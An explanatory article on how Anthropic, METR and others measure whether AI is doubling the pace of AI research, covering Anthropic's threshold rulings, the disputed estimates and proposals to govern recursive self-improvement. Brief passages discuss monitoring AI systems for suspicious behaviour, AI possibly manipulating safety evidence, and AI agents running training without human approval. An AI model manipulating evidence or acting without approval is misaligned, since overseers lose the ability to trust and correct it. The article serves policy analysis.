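Anthropic has revised its threshold more than once. In March 2025, it separated the ability to automate entry-level AI research from the ability to accelerate progress dramatically. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists another update to the threshold since February. By then, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best tests of individual research tasks had saturated, and the company rated the risk from automated research as "low" with noticeably less confidence. The rating therefore depended more on estimates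 of the pace of progress.

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

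METR read the private version and calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It thought the public version understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so saying the result was below the threshold was accurate but gave a misleading impression of safety.

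*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

### The dispute in November

Published estimates of the speed-up rose quickly in the autumn. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks before METR's benchmark analysis gave 1.9.

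The day after METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its own "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is uncertain, but it easily meets that condition.

Her case is weaker on the baseline. METR compared the latest year with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's policy also requires progress to be twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace without significant AI help. If progress was unusually fast for part of that period, twice the average might not be enough. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 also extends well below two, and the policy doesn't specify how confident Anthropic must be.

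Anthropic was more cautious at first. On 5 November, Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He said a forthcoming analysis would explain where Anthropic stood against its policy. The company had already warned in a prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

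Five days later, Anthropic amended the prospectus. According to Zinner, Anthropic now said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than its observations of current models. It also removed a sentence saying it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

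A day before this filing, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also didn't think the model was close to replacing its research staff. The system card and the filing are compatible, because the card covers one model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research. Anthropic can meet its threshold by expecting a doubling, even if no existing model has produced one.

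The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether Cotra was right about the past year. But because a pace that doubles and then stays level wouldn't meet the policy's last condition, the ruling suggests that Anthropic expects the acceleration to grow.

### What Anthropic has to do at the threshold

Reaching the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop training models. The company plans several measures of its own:

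- *Security research.* It will fund and complete ambitious projects to protect its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers.
- *Monitoring.* It will keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems.
- *Alignment tests.* It will examine Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by studying the model's internal workings.
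- *Safeguard tests.* Its own testers should become better at finding ways around Claude's safeguards than all the outside participants in its bug bounty programmes combined.
- *Reporting.* It will publish its progress in risk reports and have at least one independent expert review them.

Anthropic recommends much more for the whole industry. It says developers should be able to make a strong argument that even the most privileged insiders, including the chief executive, couldn't use the company's AI to help cause a catastrophe. They should also be able to show that their models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Since AI may by then be doing much of the safety research, Anthropic wants developers to consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence. But it doesn't commit to meeting these standards unless its competitors do the same.

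According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's own obligation at the threshold is to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic calls public goals, not hard commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and points out that Anthropic can change it at any time. Outsiders can still use the threshold as a public standard for criticising the company, but it gives them no power to stop the company.

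80,000 Hours explains that Anthropic planned to have taken specific steps to secure and monitor its AI by the time it reached the threshold. But when Anthropic filed its determination, it was still "evaluating the implications".

Anthropic has since gone further than the listed measures by delaying pretraining of its next frontier model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. Amodei described the delay as proactive, not a response to an incident.

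### Why these thresholds are hard to apply

Whether Anthropic has reached the threshold depends partly on the earlier pace used as the baseline. Suppose its capability index had been rising 12 points a year and rose 24 in the latest year. The pace would have doubled. But Infobae notes METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more normal rate was 15 points a year, the latest pace would be only 1.6 times the baseline, and Anthropic would not have reached the threshold.

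The calculation could also understate the speed-up, because AI was already helping with some research during METR's baseline period. If that help contributed 2 of the 12 points, the baseline without AI would be 10 points and the speed-up 2.4-fold. As AI becomes a normal part of research, the last period without significant AI help becomes harder to compare with the present, because companies then had fewer staff, less compute and different training methods. OpenAI fixes its baseline at 2024, but someone still has to estimate how its researchers would work today with the tools of 2024.

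Cause is even harder to establish. Anthropic said in August that it was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but that AI had been a key reason the faster pace continued. No company can rerun the year without AI to check such a claim. Anthropic requires only that automation plausibly explain much of the doubling, so it does not have to prove the cause. But reasonable people can disagree about what is plausible, especially when they see different evidence.

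Measurements of past progress also lag behind the research. Suppose the true pace doubles overnight and a company compares progress over the latest 12 months with the old rate. The measured speed-up is only 1.25x after three months and 1.5x after six, and it doesn't reach 2x until a year has passed. The delay is longer if the company measures progress only when it finishes training a model, because the research behind that model happened months earlier.

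OpenAI's measure of pace for "Critical" has a similar problem, since it is met only after several months at five times the 2024 pace. After four months, the company would have made 20 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. A superhuman research agent would also count as "Critical". OpenAI might recognise one sooner, but it would need a convincing test of research ability to do so.

Anthropic warned in its original prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

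Because Anthropic can base a ruling on expectations, it can act before the results arrive, but outsiders have to trust its forecasts. In its filing, the company didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but couldn't publish them because of Anthropic's redactions. A forecast might also be wrong. A false alarm would do little harm when the main consequence is better security and monitoring, but far more if the threshold required a company to stop training.

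### Thresholds based on how companies use AI

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, has begun a project on how to govern recursive self-improvement (RSI). In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish RSI from routine AI development and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The second question is about how a company has set up the process rather than how fast AI is improving.

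For example, a regulator could require stronger safeguards whenever AI agents choose, launch and evaluate their own training runs without human approval. An inspector could check this before the runs began, without a baseline or an estimate of how much AI had contributed to past progress. The same rule would apply to leading companies and those catching up.

But such a rule could miss acceleration in companies where people still approve each step. In Burtsev's model, the loop can sustain itself with many people involved, as long as they evaluate and adopt the AI's work efficiently. A company could also keep a person in the process who approves everything without looking closely. And a weak AI system might trigger the rule for little reason by running the entire process without improving anything. A regulator would probably need to consider both how people are involved in the process and how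 fast progress is.

According to Mathur, Amodei's proposed legislation includes limits on RSI and measures to control the pace of AI development. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and evaluators with access similar to an employee's would check their safety practices. Regulators could block training or internal use if they judged the risk unacceptable. Companies would therefore no longer decide alone whether they had crossed a threshold and what should follow.
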